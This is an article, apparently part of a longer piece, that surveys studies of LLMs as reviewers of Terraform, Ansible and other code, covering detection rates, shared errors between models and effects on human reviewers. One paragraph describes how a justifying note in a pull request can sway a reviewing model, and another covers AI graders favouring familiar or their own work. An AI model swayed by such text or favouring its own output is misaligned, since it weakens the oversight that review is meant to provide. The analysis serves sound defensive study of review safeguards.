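Firouzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers as well as authors. The review test used the 341 flawed Ansible and Puppet scripts and another 89 with no known flaw. Given a one-sentence prompt asking for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of the flaws and Gemini found 51%. The researchers then tried a guided prompt, telling the models to identify the tool, list its typical weaknesses, and search both code and comments for them.

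They scored the results with F1, which combines recall ($R$), another name for the catch rate $d$, with precision ($P$), the share of a reviewer's alarms that point to a real flaw:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If 10% of files are flawed, a reviewer that flags every file has 100% recall but 10% precision, so its F1 is only 18%.

The guided prompt raised F1 from 58% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 74% for Gemini. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from flaws that are easy to recognise in the text. Judging by the published rates for each type of flaw, it found about 160 more flaws, and about 145 of those were comments such as "TODO" or secrets written into the file.

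The guided prompt made Gemini worse at detecting "admin by default", the flaw most like `s3:*`. Gemini found eight of the nine cases with the short prompt but only four with the guided one, and its false alarms for this flaw in Ansible scripts rose from seven to 17. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that F1 can rise sharply even when detection of permission flaws gets worse.

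File length also mattered. With just the one-sentence prompt, GPT-4o found 80% of the flaws in 169 short code samples from Stack Overflow, and Gemini found 71%. An engineer who tests a model on a few pasted lines may therefore overestimate how well it will review a complete project.

Some later models do better, at least when the prompt names the flaws to look for. *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection* (Bin Bari, 2026), a University of Turku thesis, compared four models with three scanners on 56 Terraform repositories. The repositories contained 86 known misconfigurations in eight categories, and the prompt listed all eight categories. In a second round, the models also received similar code examples labeled as secure or insecure.

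| Reviewer | Flaws found without examples | Flaws found with examples | Precision (models: with examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 82 | 41% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44 | 74 | 31% |
| Devstral 2 | 47 | 58 | 34% |
| o4 Mini | 65 | 53 | 42% |
| Tfsec (scanner) | 79 | | 49% |
| Checkov (scanner) | 75 | | 39% |
| Terrascan (scanner) | 45 | | 38% |

Sonnet 4.6 found three more flaws than Tfsec, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its precision implies about 120 false alarms, compared with about 80 for Tfsec. (The accuracy figures in the thesis imply even more for Sonnet.)

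The comparison may be unfair to the models, as Bin Bari acknowledges, because the test labels came from a Tfsec scan that people then checked. If Tfsec missed a real flaw and the checkers didn't add it, a model's report of that flaw would count as a false alarm.

Bin Bari's results are a better argument for using models and scanners together than for Bin Bari's conclusion that models could replace scanners. All three scanners missed a hard-coded "test" environment that GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 recognised as a problem, but Tfsec found more of the over-permissive access policies. The prompt described such policies by their wildcards, so the models were looking for the same asterisks as a scanner would. Neither Bin Bari nor Firouzi and colleagues told the models what each job needed, so their results don't show whether a model would object to `s3:DeleteObject` in the backup policy.

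Some comparisons don't measure false alarms. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) ranks models and rule-based tools by the number of misconfigurations they report in Helm charts, which are packages of Kubernetes settings. The top-ranked model reported many more than the tools did, but false alarms count toward this ranking as much as real misconfigurations do.

### Whether two models miss the same flaws

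A second model adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree when they are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

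Choosing a different developer's model helped only slightly, since having the same developer raised agreement by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. Accuracy made a bigger difference. Better models make fewer errors, but they are more likely to share the ones they make. According to the researchers' regression for the first set, two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree in about 74% of the cases where both are wrong.

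These figures come from exam-style questions, so the 60% isn't the chance that a reviewing model would miss a flaw in a generated policy. A little evidence suggests that models also converge when writing configurations. Firouzi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini answer Stack Overflow questions about Ansible and Puppet. On an automatic measure of text similarity, the two models' answers contained code that was 73% similar, but only 41% similar to the code in the accepted human answers. A reviewing model that would have written `s3:*` itself may be less likely to flag it.

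In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and a fresh session of Opus 4.6. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52% for two sessions of the same model and 37% to 46% for different models.

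Two reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one of its reviews combined with one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from independence, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the models, did no better than the author model reviewing its own work.

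Starting a new conversation also made little difference. The author model's F1 was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the one where it wrote the work, a gap that was not statistically significant.

Song's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the same-model sessions have no raw output to check. The errors were also planted rather than made by the author model, so the experiment leaves out the case that matters most to a company. It can't show whether a model overlooks its own misunderstandings, such as reading "clear out old copies" as permission to delete invoices.

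### Favouring familiar work

A reviewing model may also overrate its own work or similar work. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. This happens because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Hiding the author's name won't remove any preference an AI reviewer has for a familiar style. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok score plans for defending computer networks, and swapped the labels that named the model behind each plan. Over 108 comparisons, a plan's score changed by an average of 0.0 when it was labeled with the grader's own name. The text of the plans stayed the same, so the graders could still have preferred a familiar style.

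*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that AI graders favour text similar to what they have learned to produce, whoever wrote it, so the bias can persist when a company switches to a different model. The size of this bias is hard to measure because a model's preference for its own answers may be justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one, and may be right every time.

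### What AI comments do to human reviewers

If a company doesn't want a model to decide alone, it can show the model's comments to a human reviewer. Tufano and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. The developers did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. For a third of the reviews, they had only the code. For another third, they also had a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and for the rest, a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but told participants that they were automatically generated.

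| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led people to report more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. In one program, ChatGPT suggested comments for code that was already clear. In another, it missed a bug that used base 8 instead of 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, but with 24 reviews per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect real differences.

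ChatGPT's comments also influenced where participants looked. They kept 89% of the problems it had raised and added few of the planted ones it had missed. Those who worked without help commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. Companies assign two people to a change so that one can notice what the other misses, but this is less likely if both start from the same list. With the backup policy, a comment about missing access logs could lead both reviewers to discuss logging and overlook the permission to delete.

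Studies published since then have found different effects on review time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which an AI system proposed code in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt they had to check the proposed code too. The increase disappeared when the tool collapsed the proposals in the reviewer's view. Neither result shows whether reviewers caught more flaws.

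In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI review comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 28% said the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least that often.

### Approving, advising and blocking

The best argument for letting a model approve changes is that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, which Bosch and colleagues describe as a "validation burden". A model can read every line of 2,000 changes, along with the Terraform files that a busy reviewer wouldn't open, and fatigue doesn't make it skim. AI-only review is already common for changes made by AI agents in public projects.

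For the kinds of flaw listed in its prompt, such a reviewer can look better on paper than a person. Suppose a model catches 95% of flawed changes and wrongly rejects a third of the sound ones, roughly Sonnet 4.6's rates for the eight categories in the Turku thesis. If 30% of submitted changes are flawed, about 3% of the approved ones are, compared with about 19% under the invented rates used earlier for human review ($d = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$). But nobody can list every way in which a policy might exceed what a job needs, so the 95% rate doesn't apply to all flaws.

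The text accompanying a change can also sway a model's review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that the framing of a prompt can influence a model's judgement, and one of the manipulations in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) is to attach a long note justifying the code without changing the code. Coding agents routinely write such notes as pull request descriptions. If the description claims that the backup job needs full access "to manage old files", the reviewing model may accept the claim, whereas a solver does not read the description.

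Developers often ignore a model's review when it is purely advisory. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 60–70% of AI comments remain unresolved. The participants who kept 89% of ChatGPT's points only had to leave them in a review, not fix the code. If a model comments on 90% of flawed changes but developers act on only 19% of those comments, the review stops about 17% of the flaws. The figure may be higher for serious flaws, since many of the ignored comments were probably about trivial matters.

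A company can avoid both problems by letting the model block changes but not approve them. If the model reports that the policy allows `s3:DeleteObject` and the script never calls it, an engineer can confirm this in a minute. A report of no problems gives the engineer nothing specific to confirm, so approval has to come from a policy comparison or a person. Since more than half of even Sonnet 4.6's alarms were false, the company would have to block changes only for a few serious faults, such as excess permissions, and let an engineer other than the author dismiss a false alarm with a written reason.

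Tufano and colleagues recommend using the automated review only after the manual one. If a reviewer compares the backup policy with the script before reading the model's comments, they can't influence where she looks first, but they can still help her find what she missed.
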